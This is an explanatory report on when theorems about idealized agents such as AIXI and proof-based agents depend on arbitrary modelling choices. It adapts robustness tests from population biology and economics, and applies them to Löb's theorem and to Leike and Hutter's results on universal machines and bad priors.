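# When conclusions about idealized agents depend on the formal model

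## What a formal model of an agent assumes

An idealized agent is a mathematical object that takes in information, holds beliefs and chooses actions, defined precisely enough that one can prove theorems about what it will do. Economists have long worked with such agents. AI safety researchers want them because the systems they worry about most do not exist yet and so cannot be tested. A theorist can instead define an agent that reasons as well as the mathematics allows, derive how this limiting case behaves, and hope that real systems come to resemble it as they improve.

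Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used a comparison with chess to argue for working this way in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect chess player, which builds the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the final positions. No computer can build that tree, but a programmer who knows about it knows what a practical chess program is approximating. Without that knowledge, Soares and Fallenstein say, it would be hard to justify confidence in any shortcut. Edgar Allan Poe, who lacked the idea in 1836, concluded that no machine could play chess.

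Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence has its own version of Shannon's tree, and whether finding it would make anyone safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, count this line of work among the most controversial approaches to AI safety. The work continues, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still recommends theorems about ideal programs to mathematicians who want to enter the field, even though AI agents already browse the web and carry out complex projects.

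A theorem about an idealized agent applies only to agents that fit its formal definition. Some parts of that definition express a view about what agents are like, while others are there only because the formalism required some choice. The proof uses both, and it is hard to tell them apart by reading it.

### The choices in a setting

In this report, a *setting* is the full list of mathematical choices that define an idealized agent and its world. Any setting must specify at least five things.

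One assumption is about how the agent and the world connect. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and never has to think about his own brain, which is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can meet copies of herself or be harmed. The paper calls agents like Alexei "dualistic". An agent like Emmy is an *embedded agent*, which is part of the world it reasons about and can be changed by it.

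A setting must also specify what the agent values and what it believes before it has seen anything, meaning which worlds it treats as possible and how much weight it gives each one. Common ways to represent values are a reward, which is a number that arrives with the agent's observations, and a utility function, which scores whole courses of events. Levine describes a third option, borrowed from neuroscience, in which the goal is a probability distribution g over the observations the agent would like to receive. An agent that only minimizes its expected surprise relative to g picks the same policy as one that maximizes the expected sum of log g, so in that case this option differs from using a reward only in notation.

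How much the agent can compute matters more than it may seem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Under standard probability theory, a reasoner can be unsure which machine is in the box, but one who knows exactly how the machine is built must also know which chute the ball will come out of. A real reasoner can know how the machine is built and still be unable to work out where the ball will go. The last assumption concerns what the agent can know about its own source code, its future actions and the reliability of its reasoning.

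Besides these five assumptions, a formal model specifies smaller details, such as which action the agent takes when two score equally and the order in which it searches for proofs. Few people reading a theorem about agents would expect these details to matter.

### AIXI

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. This section follows the definition in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015).

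Time is divided into cycles. In cycle t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history.

Given a sequence of actions, an environment ν assigns a probability to each sequence of percepts, and percepts may not depend on later actions. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, by printing better and better lower bounds. Writers usually shorten this to "all computable environments". A program may run forever without producing the next percept, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. The missing amount is the *semimeasure loss*. Leike and Hutter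 say one could interpret it as the chance that the environment ends or that the agent dies, but add that "nothing hinges on the interpretation" and that the device is mainly a technical trick.

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it averages over all of them:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so simpler environments start with more weight. Program length depends on the programming language, which is set by a reference computer called the *universal machine*. As the agent receives percepts, Bayes's rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them.

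A discount sequence γ₁, γ₂, … with a finite sum makes sufficiently distant rewards count for little. The value of a policy is the expected total γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + … under the mixture ξ, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is a policy that has the highest possible value after every history, and it may choose any action among those that tie. Demski and Garrabrant give a slightly different formula, also called AIXI, with a fixed last cycle and no discounting.

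For example, suppose an agent acts for two cycles, counts both rewards equally, and considers only two possible environments. Lever A gives a reward of 0.4 in both. Lever B always gives 1 in the first environment and always gives 0 in the second. If the shortest program for the first environment has 11 bits and the shortest for the second has 10, the second gets twice the weight, so their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. A single pull of B has an expected reward of 1/3, which is less than A gives, but the best plan still starts with B. If B gives 1, the agent pulls it again and ends with 2. If B gives 0, the agent switches to A and ends with 0.4. This plan averages about 0.93, against 0.8 for pulling A twice. The agent's definition includes no term for curiosity, and the agent tries the unfamiliar lever only because the information may bring reward later.

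AIXI does the same over infinitely many environments, and no program can carry out the full calculation. AIXI is therefore a dualistic agent in a strong sense, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a world containing a second AIXI is not among the worlds the first can consider.

### Agents that act on proofs

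Proof-based agents come from a different tradition and share almost none of this formalism. In the simplest design, which Demski and Garrabrant use, the agent is a program A and the world is a program U, and each can refer to the other's source code. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs this action, then U outputs that payoff", and chooses an action based on what it has proved. The design has no probabilities and no channel separating the two programs, and it treats the agent's output as another fact about the world that contains the agent.

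The proofs usually take place in *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which consist of rules for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction. Arithmetic can be used to discuss agents because a program is a string of symbols, which can be coded as a number, so a claim about what a program outputs becomes a claim about numbers.

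Proofs are strings of symbols, so they can be coded as numbers. Levine separates two statements that are easy to confuse. "PA proves φ" is a mathematician's assertion, made from outside PA, that a finite proof ending in φ exists. "Some number codes a valid PA proof of φ" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, usually written □φ, and it can appear as a step in other PA proofs.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem about how the two relate:

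If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

The philosopher Graham Priest, in Inference (2021), sets out the short proof using three facts about provability. First, if PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that the sentence is provable. Second, PA proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. Third, PA proves □A → □□A, which means that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

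Suppose PA proves □A → A. Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences gives a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → A). L means roughly "if this sentence is provable, then A".

1. PA proves L → (□L → A), so by the first two facts it proves □L → (□□L → □A).
2. By the third fact it proves □L → □□L. Putting these together, it proves □L → □A.
3. The assumption was □A → A, so PA proves □L → A.
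4. But □L → A is exactly what L amounts to, so PA proves L. By the first fact it then proves □L, and with line 3 it proves A.

Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic (PA) believes that whatever it proves is true, and so accepts every sentence of the form □A → A ("if PA proves A, then A"). But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove such a sentence only when it already proves A. When A is "0 = 1", the implication amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove it unless PA is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes this as a problem of self-trust.

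Priest is less comfortable with Löb's theorem than most logicians are. If we replace "provable" with "true" in the sentence L, nearly the same steps prove any statement, which is known as Curry's paradox. The usual reply is that the general principle about truth is false, while the one about provability is true but can't be proved in PA. Priest thinks a system meant to capture arithmetic should be able to prove arithmetic's true principles, so he looks to non-standard logics in which the derivation fails. The agents in this literature use ordinary logic, in which Löb's theorem holds.

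Löb's theorem matters for these agents because of self-reference. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced an introduction to the theorem, Patrick LaVictoire explains that it describes what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. Suppose an agent searches for a proof of some sentence P and, if it finds one, acts in a way that makes P true. If PA can prove this about the agent's code, then PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and the agent acts accordingly, whether or not P is good for it.

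Two other models of a reasoner relax the requirement for proof or limit the available computation. A *logical inductor* is a computable process that assigns probabilities to logical sentences so that no efficient trader betting against those probabilities can exploit it without limit. A *bounded reasoner* is any agent that can do only a finite amount of computation, such as a program that searches only proofs up to a certain length. There is a bounded form of Löb's theorem for such programs.

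### Artifacts and survival

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that difficulties stemming from Löb's theorem "may seem like artifacts of models rooted in formal logic", since practical agents will reason with uncertainty and not by formal proof. They thought this suspicion was mistaken in that case. But it is a reasonable suspicion about any theorem in this area, and it needs to be stated precisely.

A conclusion *survives* a change of setting if one can still derive it afterward, perhaps in weaker form. An *artifact* is a conclusion that holds only because of a choice in the setting that nobody intended as a claim about agents.

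Neither term means the same as "false assumption". Every setting contains false assumptions, and most do no harm. For example, AIXI assumes unlimited computing, which no real agent has. But the conclusion that a reward maximizer will sometimes try a worse-looking action to learn from it doesn't depend on that assumption, since the example of the two levers reached it with a few lines of arithmetic. The conclusion that an agent with unlimited computing never gives up anything for the result of a calculation does depend on it. It follows because such an agent already knows every result a calculation could give it, as with the ball in the box, and it no longer follows if the agent's computing is limited.

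Whether a conclusion survives depends on which part of the model changes. Suppose a different universal machine makes the shortest program for the generous environment 13 bits long instead of 11 and leaves the other at 10. The weights are now 1 to 8, starting with lever B is worth about 0.58, and the agent pulls A twice and never finds out what reward B gives. The prediction about this lever therefore depends on the choice of universal machine, even though the general point about information still holds when computing is limited.

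Philosophers of economics have studied a similar problem, since economists also prove theorems about idealized agents. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, classify assumptions by their role in the model. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism the modeller wants to make claims about. Galilean assumptions leave out some factor known to matter, as physicists leave out friction. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics workable. On their account, we may learn something about the world from a result that changes with a substantial or Galilean assumption, but a result that changes with a tractability assumption is suspect. For AIXI, the maximizing of expected reward looks substantial, unlimited computing looks Galilean, and the universal machine and the rule for ties belong with the tractability assumptions.

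They were answering critics, including the philosopher James Woodward, who held that deriving a result again from different assumptions does not make it more credible. The critics have a point when every set of assumptions shares the same error, because deriving the result again will not expose it. If a conclusion still holds when the assumptions change, that shows it does not depend on one particular falsehood, but it is not evidence that any actual machine behaves as the conclusion describes. One of the five tests in the next section examines the premises that every version of a proof keeps.

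Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, objects to the sorting itself. Some tractability assumptions have a known correct replacement. Ecologists treat animal populations as continuous quantities for convenience, but animals come in whole numbers, so the sensible response is to use whole numbers and see how the results change. Varying an assumption across alternatives is the right method only when no alternative is the correct one. Fuller's distinction applies fairly well to agents. We know in which direction to correct the assumption of unlimited computing, because every real machine is finite. Leike and Hutter report that the search for a natural choice of universal machine has not succeeded, so that assumption has no known correct replacement.

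## How to test whether a result depends on the model

Philosophers of science use the term *robustness analysis* for varying a model's assumptions to see which conclusions stay the same. The idea comes from biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed out that a faithful model of species that interact and evolve might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Biologists therefore use simple models they know to be false, which makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Maps don't raise this problem because we know that distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground, that the colours mean nothing, and that magnifying the paper won't reveal more streets.

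Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agreed on a result, he called it a robust theorem, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One example is his claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two separate habitats, another with a continuous range of conditions, and a third that specified the genetics.

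Levins also gave an example that fails. In the standard equation for a population x with a ceiling K, x' = rx(K − x)/K, the number r is supposed to measure how fast a small population grows. But if the ceiling drops below the current population, K − x becomes negative, and a larger r makes the population shrink faster. One can then derive that fast-breeding species have smaller populations on average. Levins says that nobody intended r to have this property when defining it. If an outside predator also removes a fixed share of the animals, the result can reverse, because fast breeders replace their losses sooner. The original result is an artifact in the sense of the previous section.

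In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness". Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen explain in *Robustness analysis* (2023) that this arises when people wrongly assume that their models are independent of each other. In 2006 another philosopher, Michael Weisberg, turned Levins's advice into a procedure, which *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) summarizes. One checks that several models share a property, looks for the common structure that produces it, works out what that structure means in the world, and then tests how sensitive the models are to small changes. Weisberg's main example was a model of predators and prey simple enough to work through in full.

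### Predators, prey and poison

Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators, and let x' and y' be the rates at which they change. The Lotka–Volterra equations are

x' = ax − bxy
y' = −cy + dxy

Left alone, the prey multiply at rate a and the predators starve at rate c. The terms with xy represent meetings between the two species, which reduce the number of prey and feed the predators. If a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.02, the prey hold steady when there are 10 predators (a = by), and the predators hold steady when there are 25 prey (dx = c).

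From any other starting point with both species present, the two populations rise and fall in an endless cycle. Their averages over a full cycle are still 25 and 10. Dividing the first equation by x shows why. The left side becomes the rate of change of log x, and since log x returns to its starting value after each cycle, a − by must average to zero.

A poison that kills both species at rate 0.2 lowers the prey's growth rate from 1 to 0.8 and raises the predators' death rate from 0.5 to 0.7. The balance moves to 0.7/0.02 = 35 prey and 0.8/0.1 = 8 predators, so the poison increases the number of prey even though it kills them too. The mathematician Vito Volterra used this result, now called the Volterra principle, to explain puzzling fishery statistics from the Adriatic. The share of predatory fish went up when there was less fishing during the First World War, and went down again when fishing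 resumed after the war.

One obvious fault of the model is that prey without predators would multiply forever. Suppose the habitat can support at most 100 prey, so their growth term becomes ax(1 − x/100). Small swings around the balance point now shrink by half about every 5.5 units of time, and the populations settle down, so the endless cycles were an artifact of leaving out the ceiling. But the poison still moves the balance from 25 prey to 35, while the predators drop from 7.5 to 4.5.

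It survives only in a weaker form, though, as a stronger poison makes clear:

| Rate at which the poison kills | No ceiling on prey | Ceiling of 100 prey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 prey, 10 predators | 25 prey, 7.5 predators |
| 0.2 | 35 prey, 8 predators | 35 prey, 4.5 predators |
| 0.8 | 65 prey, 2 predators | 20 prey, no predators |

With a ceiling, a poison that kills at a rate above 0.5 wipes out the predators, and raising the rate further only harms the prey. Above 0.75, there are fewer prey than with no poison.

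The missing ceiling also shows that whether an idealization is harmless depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Cartwright (2007), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, defends Galilean assumptions, such as the absence of friction, but argues that other unrealistic assumptions can be "totally misleading". Economists may find these hard to avoid, she argues, because their models yield nothing interesting without added structure, and the conclusion may then come from that structure. Leaving out the ceiling looks like removing friction, and it has little effect on the result for a mild poison, but the cycles arise entirely from the omission.

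Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, checked the poison result by varying the numbers, changing the form of the equations, and replacing the equations with computer simulations of individual animals. The principle held each time. They concluded that it holds, other things being equal, whenever more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators.

That turned out to be too general. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* proves a theorem about models in which the prey's growth per head never increases as prey become more numerous, and each predator catches more when there are more prey. In these models, a poison always lowers the number of predators relative to prey at the balance point. Weisberg and Reisman relied on the condition on growth per head but never listed it, and without it the principle can fail. According to the paper, growth per head can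 realistically increase while a prey population is still small. In the example above, suppose the growth rate is 1 when there are 25 prey but 1.8 when there are 35. The same poison then moves the balance point from 25 prey and 10 predators to 35 prey and 16 predators, raising the proportion of predators. The balance point is unstable with growth of this kind, so real populations would not settle there, but the example still refutes the general statement.

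### Five tests for theorems about agents

This report takes the five tests below from the literature on robustness and adapts them to idealized agents. No author proposes them as a set. A conclusion can pass some and fail others, so one test can't replace another.

In the *encoding test*, one changes a choice that the theorist never meant as a claim about agents, such as the universal machine, the zero point of reward, the order in which an agent searches for proofs, or the rule for ties. A conclusion passes if it still follows under every permissible version of that choice. For example, the finding that the poison increases prey by 40 percent passes, because counting prey in dozens changes the value of d but not the percentage. The statement "x is larger than y" fails, because 25 prey become about 2 when counted in dozens. The previous section's prediction about whether an agent will try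 lever B also fails, because it depends on the universal machine. Sometimes a failure shows that the choice was a claim about agents after all. Moving the zero point of reward matters for an agent that can die, under either of the two usual formal definitions of death, even though it resembles switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Idealized agents often have infinite resources, such as unlimited computing time or memory. The *limit test* replaces an infinite resource with a large finite one. A conclusion passes if the finite agent's behaviour approaches the ideal agent's as the resource grows, and it helps to know how quickly. In the original predator–prey model, the ceiling on prey is infinite. As the ceiling rises from 100 to 10,000, the number of predators at balance rises from 7.5 to 9.975, close to the original 10, so that conclusion passes.

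The endless cycles fail the limit test because small swings shrink under any finite ceiling. With a ceiling of 10,000, they take about 555 units of time to shrink by half. Over a fixed period, however, a high enough ceiling makes the two models as similar as one likes, so it is important to specify whether a claim is about the next thousand steps or the infinite future. Mathematicians call a limit singular when behavior at the limit differs in kind from behavior near it, and regular otherwise. This distinction will matter for agents with access to an oracle.

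In the *second-setting test*, a theorist tries to derive the conclusion again in a setting that shares few assumptions with the first. Weisberg and Reisman did this when they moved from equations to simulated animals. A theorist who has proved something about AIXI might try to prove it about agents that act on proofs. The conclusion passes if the second derivation works without adjustments made only to recover the result. This condition is easy to violate. Houkes and colleagues report that two of them raised this problem for the simulated animals in 2012. They argued that if researchers discard a simulation because it lacks the Volterra property and build a more sophisticated one that has it, the researchers have used the property to calibrate the simulation. The agreement then gives no further reason to believe the principle.

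Failing to derive a result from a second model can be more useful than succeeding. Houkes and colleagues describe models of how communication among scientists affects what they discover. Several types of model gave similar results, but one in which the simulated scientists exchange arguments did not. By comparing that model with the others, its builders could identify the assumptions responsible for the difference and say more precisely which kinds of research the earlier results applied to.

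The *premise test* starts with the proof. We look for a premise the proof needs, preferably by finding an example in which the premise is false and the conclusion fails. We then ask whether the agents we care about satisfy that premise. The conclusion passes if there is good reason to think they do. For instance, the earlier conclusion that an agent never gives up anything for the result of a calculation fails the test, because its proof assumes unlimited computing power, which no real agent has. The test is harder to apply in cases like the Volterra principle, where an essential premise goes unnoticed because every model anyone tried satisfied it.

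Some theorems state only that a certain prior, trader or sequence of actions exists. A proof that some prior makes an agent behave absurdly may concern a single prior constructed for that purpose. The *typicality test* asks whether the conclusion holds for most of the admissible cases. For a theorem to pass, the theorist has to define "most", because there are usually infinitely many cases and no neutral way to count them. The closest equivalent in the biological literature is Weisberg and Reisman's check on the numbers in the equations. The endless cycles in the original predator–prey model are typical, since they follow from every starting point except the balance point. They are still an artifact of the model, because a conclusion that is typical in one setting can fail when the setting changes.

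### Can false models support a true conclusion?

The best-known attack on robustness analysis is Orzack and Sober's *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). They argued that if all the models imply a result and we know that one of the models is true, the result is true. If we know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement does not show that the result is true. It may reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world". Orzack and Sober also doubted that the models could be independent in the way Levins needed, since rival models of the same thing contradict each other and at most one can be true.

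All the versions of the predator–prey model above assume that the poison has no effect on hunting. Suppose instead that poisoned prey are slower and easier to catch, so that b and d both go up by half. The balance is then 0.7/0.03, or about 23 prey, whatever the ceiling, which is fewer than the 25 there were without any poison. Someone who varied only the ceiling would get the same wrong answer each time and would not notice the assumption about hunting.

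Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that they had misunderstood the structure of the argument. A model has a core C, which the modeller believes or wants to test, and a variable part V, which is there for convenience, so the model is not simply true or false as a whole. Suppose that C with V₁ implies the result R, C with V₂ also implies R, and so on through a list of alternatives. Then C implies R whenever any alternative on the list holds. If the list covers every possibility, C implies R by itself. If it doesn't, a longer and more varied list still gives more reason to think that R depends on C. Levins described the aim as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing". Whether C is true is a matter for observation, which in his account helps modellers choose the core and later test its predictions.

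This reply works, but it makes robustness analysis less powerful than the slogan about truth and lies suggests. In the example, the assumption that poison does not affect hunting belongs to the core, so researchers have to check it by observing the animals. Kuorikoski and colleagues took much the same position when they answered similar criticism in 2012. As Houkes and colleagues summarize it, robustness can raise confidence in a result if the core assumptions are reasonably realistic and there is no reason to think that the convenient assumptions all distort the result in the same way.

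Theorists of idealized agents have an advantage over biologists because they can sometimes cover every alternative with one proof, for example by showing that a statement holds for every universal machine. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* recommends this approach where possible, because a general theorem replaces a collection of separate models and makes the necessary conditions explicit. But it rarely works for models built in different mathematical frameworks. A single theorem is unlikely to cover both AIXI and an agent that searches for proofs in arithmetic, so the second-setting test will still require judgement about whether two results are really the same. Two such different settings can also share a core assumption, such as that the agent picks the action it calculates will lead to the best outcome. The premise test is needed to check that assumption.

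### The dispute over experiments

Biologists can test a model of a fish population by counting fish. It is less clear what observations would test a theory of ideal agents, and some think the question is misguided. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025), who works on the mathematical theory of agents, finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to that work. Building a powerful agent as an experiment would be dangerous, and Altair thinks existing AI models don't display the phenomenon in question. Researchers already know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but they don't understand what follows from them.

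Altair's model for this kind of research is the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what machines can and cannot compute, probably without help from experiments. People also invented programming languages that could express any computation before they built computers that could run them. Altair adds that cosmologists have explained the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it, and that nuclear physicists got detonations mostly right on the first attempt. These last two examples are weaker because cosmologists had telescopes and the physicists had years of laboratory measurements.

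A long reply posted under the essay rejects the whole approach. The critic argues that most elegant mathematics never has a practical use, that we remember the exceptions because they are striking, and that computation may be one of the rare intuitive ideas that is easy to formalize. The critic adds that theories can already be tested on humans, who behave like agents only in some respects, and on AI models, which anyone can easily question. If a theory doesn't help explain humans or current AI models, the critic sees no reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI systems, which will not be ideal agents either.

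Another participant defended armchair reasoning by listing its successes, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Leo Szilard's analysis of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to break the second law of thermodynamics. The critic answered that such ideas became reliable only after scientists had tested and corrected them, and rejected some.

Both sides are right about different tests. Experiments on language models can't show whether a theorem about AIXI depends on the universal machine, because that is a mathematical question. The limit test, the typicality test and most of the second-setting test are also mathematical. But half of the premise test concerns what real systems are like. Altair's claim that existing models don't display the phenomenon is an observation about those models, and it becomes less convincing as AI agents take on longer and more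 complicated projects. Researchers can check whether such an agent ranks outcomes consistently, or whether it gives up reward now to gain information for later.

The limit test also gives experimenters something to look for. If a conclusion holds only for an agent with infinite resources, no observation of a real system bears on it. But if behaviour approaches the ideal as resources grow, more capable real systems should come closer to the ideal, provided that they satisfy the theorem's other premises. If they didn't, that would be a reason to doubt that they satisfy those premises.

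## AIXI's optimality and the choice of universal machine

AIXI weights each environment by the length of the shortest program for it, and that length depends on the universal machine. For compressing and predicting data, this dependence is nearly harmless because of the *invariance theorem*. If a text has a short program in Python, it also has a fairly short one in LISP, because one can write a Python interpreter in LISP and add the Python program to it. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the text, so changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. The constant may be large, but *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains that it stops mattering once the text is long enough.

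Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the inventors of this measure of complexity, doubted in 1965 that anyone could choose a language non-arbitrarily. But he expected the complexities measured with reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, which is very little compared with the length of *War and Peace*. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) gives a rough estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the size of old interpreters.

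The constant also limits how much the language matters for prediction. Suppose the shortest program that generates a sequence of bits is K bits long. A predictor gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and predicts whichever next bit has more total weight. Each wrong prediction rules out the programs that made it, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program keeps its weight of 2^(−K) throughout, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes. If a different universal machine needs a 10,000-bit interpreter to run the same programs, the limit rises to K + 10,000, however long the sequence is. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in this field only prove theorems that hold for every universal machine, which amounts to applying the encoding test.

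Leike and Hutter showed that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI. A predictor finds out whether each prediction was right, whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Bayes's rule changes the relative weight of two environments only when they assign different probabilities to what the agent observes. If they differ only in how they respond to an action the agent avoids, their relative weight never changes.

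Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this in *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* with two environments called Heaven and Hell. In both, an output of 0 earns a small reward, such as 0.1. An output of 1 leads to a reward of 1 forever in Heaven and 0 forever in Hell. If the universal machine makes Hell 20 times as probable as Heaven, an output of 1 has an expected reward of 1/21, or about 0.048, per cycle, so the agent keeps choosing 0. After a million cycles Hell is still 20 times as probable, because both environments give the same reward for an output of 0. Making Hell's program 5 bits shorter than Heaven's is more than enough to produce that ratio.

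### Two bad priors

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles, after which rewards don't count. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The prior uses a new machine, built from an ordinary machine U, that reads the first m bits of each program as a mask and runs the rest on U. In each cycle where the mask has a 1, the new machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it on.

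If m is 1 and some program p on U rewards only action 0, then p turns into two programs of the same length on the new machine. One rewards action 0 and the other rewards action 1, so together they favor neither action. The same happens with every program and for any m, so the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward. Every policy is then optimal, and what AIXI does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

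This result is weaker than it looks because the new machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and its designer must know the agent's lifetime. The construction stops working if the agent lives longer. Prediction has a similar problem early on, since a predictor limited to K mistakes could still get all of the first m bits wrong when K is larger than m.

The *dogmatic prior* works for agents with an unlimited lifetime too. Choose any policy π that a program can compute, such as doing nothing, and let ξ be an ordinary AIXI mixture. Leike and Hutter define a hostile environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. The new mixture is

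ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment in ξ keeps some weight in ξ′, so the new prior still counts as universal. Taking ε = 0.1 gives ν a starting weight of 0.5 and ξ a starting weight of 0.05.

1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so their weights stay at 10 to 1. The posterior probability of ν is always 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and that of ξ is about 0.091.
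2. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.091.
3. If the agent obeys, ν and ξ give it the same expected value. As long as this value is above 0.1, obeying is the only optimal choice.

The agent can obey π for a million cycles without seeing evidence against ν. It has a reason to consider deviating only if the value of obeying falls to about 0.1, and a smaller ε can make that threshold arbitrarily low. If the agent earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with this prior will be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time.

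The universal machine that defines the dogmatic prior can be close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that it needs only about 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs when ε is 0.1, and about 10 when ε is 0.001. A difference of that size would cause a predictor to make at most a few more mistakes, but it can keep an agent from ever learning what its other actions do.

Leike and Hutter's argument applies to Bayesian reinforcement learners generally, so AIXI's unlimited computing power is not responsible for this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad prior, which stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

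### In what sense AIXI is optimal

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V_ν(π)

Here V_ν(π) is the value of policy π in environment ν. AIXI gets the highest possible score because this is the quantity it maximizes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound of this measure and says the main difficulty is that neither AIXI nor the score is computable. The upper-bound claim is correct, but only if the agent and the score use the same universal machine.

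Leike and Hutter show that any version of AIXI can score near the bottom when intelligence is measured with a different universal prior. For any such AIXI, there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever to agents that start with the same action as that AIXI, and 1 forever to all others. Some universal prior gives this environment 99 percent of the weight. Under that prior, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With a dogmatic prior, even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent therefore fails the encoding test, because it depends on the choice of universal machine.

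Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds for every universal machine, but only because it holds for every policy, as Leike and Hutter found. Suppose a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well as π in every environment.

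A more useful result, which also holds for every universal machine, is that while AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's future reward converges to the true value with probability 1. An agent with the dogmatic prior therefore learns the true value of obedience, though it may stay wrong about every alternative.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment with non-zero prior probability. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample, because it gives every computable environment non-zero probability and AIXI can still fail to become optimal under it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* more accurately describes the claim as a conjecture that turned out to fail for some priors. The claim holds for Bayesian agents in a much smaller class of environments, where the agent can always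 get from any state to any other, provided that the agent looks further ahead as time passes.

### Are the bad priors contrived?

Several people who discussed Armstrong's post thought that the problem would arise only in a language designed to create it. One of them suggested that an ordinary language such as C++ would probably be fine, but admitted that this was not a proof. Another participant objected that choosing 0 is sensible if the agent believes Hell is that likely. The response was that the belief itself is the problem, since the choice of language made Hell artificially probable.

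The typicality test depends on whether ordinary universal machines avoid the problem, but it is hard to say which machines are typical. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to derive an answer from how easily machines simulate each other. In his approach, a random process jumps from one machine to another, and shorter interpreters make a jump more likely. If the share of time spent on each machine stabilized, those shares could serve as natural weights, but Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists. An alternative is to require a short interpreter in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but then the reference machine has to be chosen. The dogmatic machine would also meet this requirement when its policy is simple.

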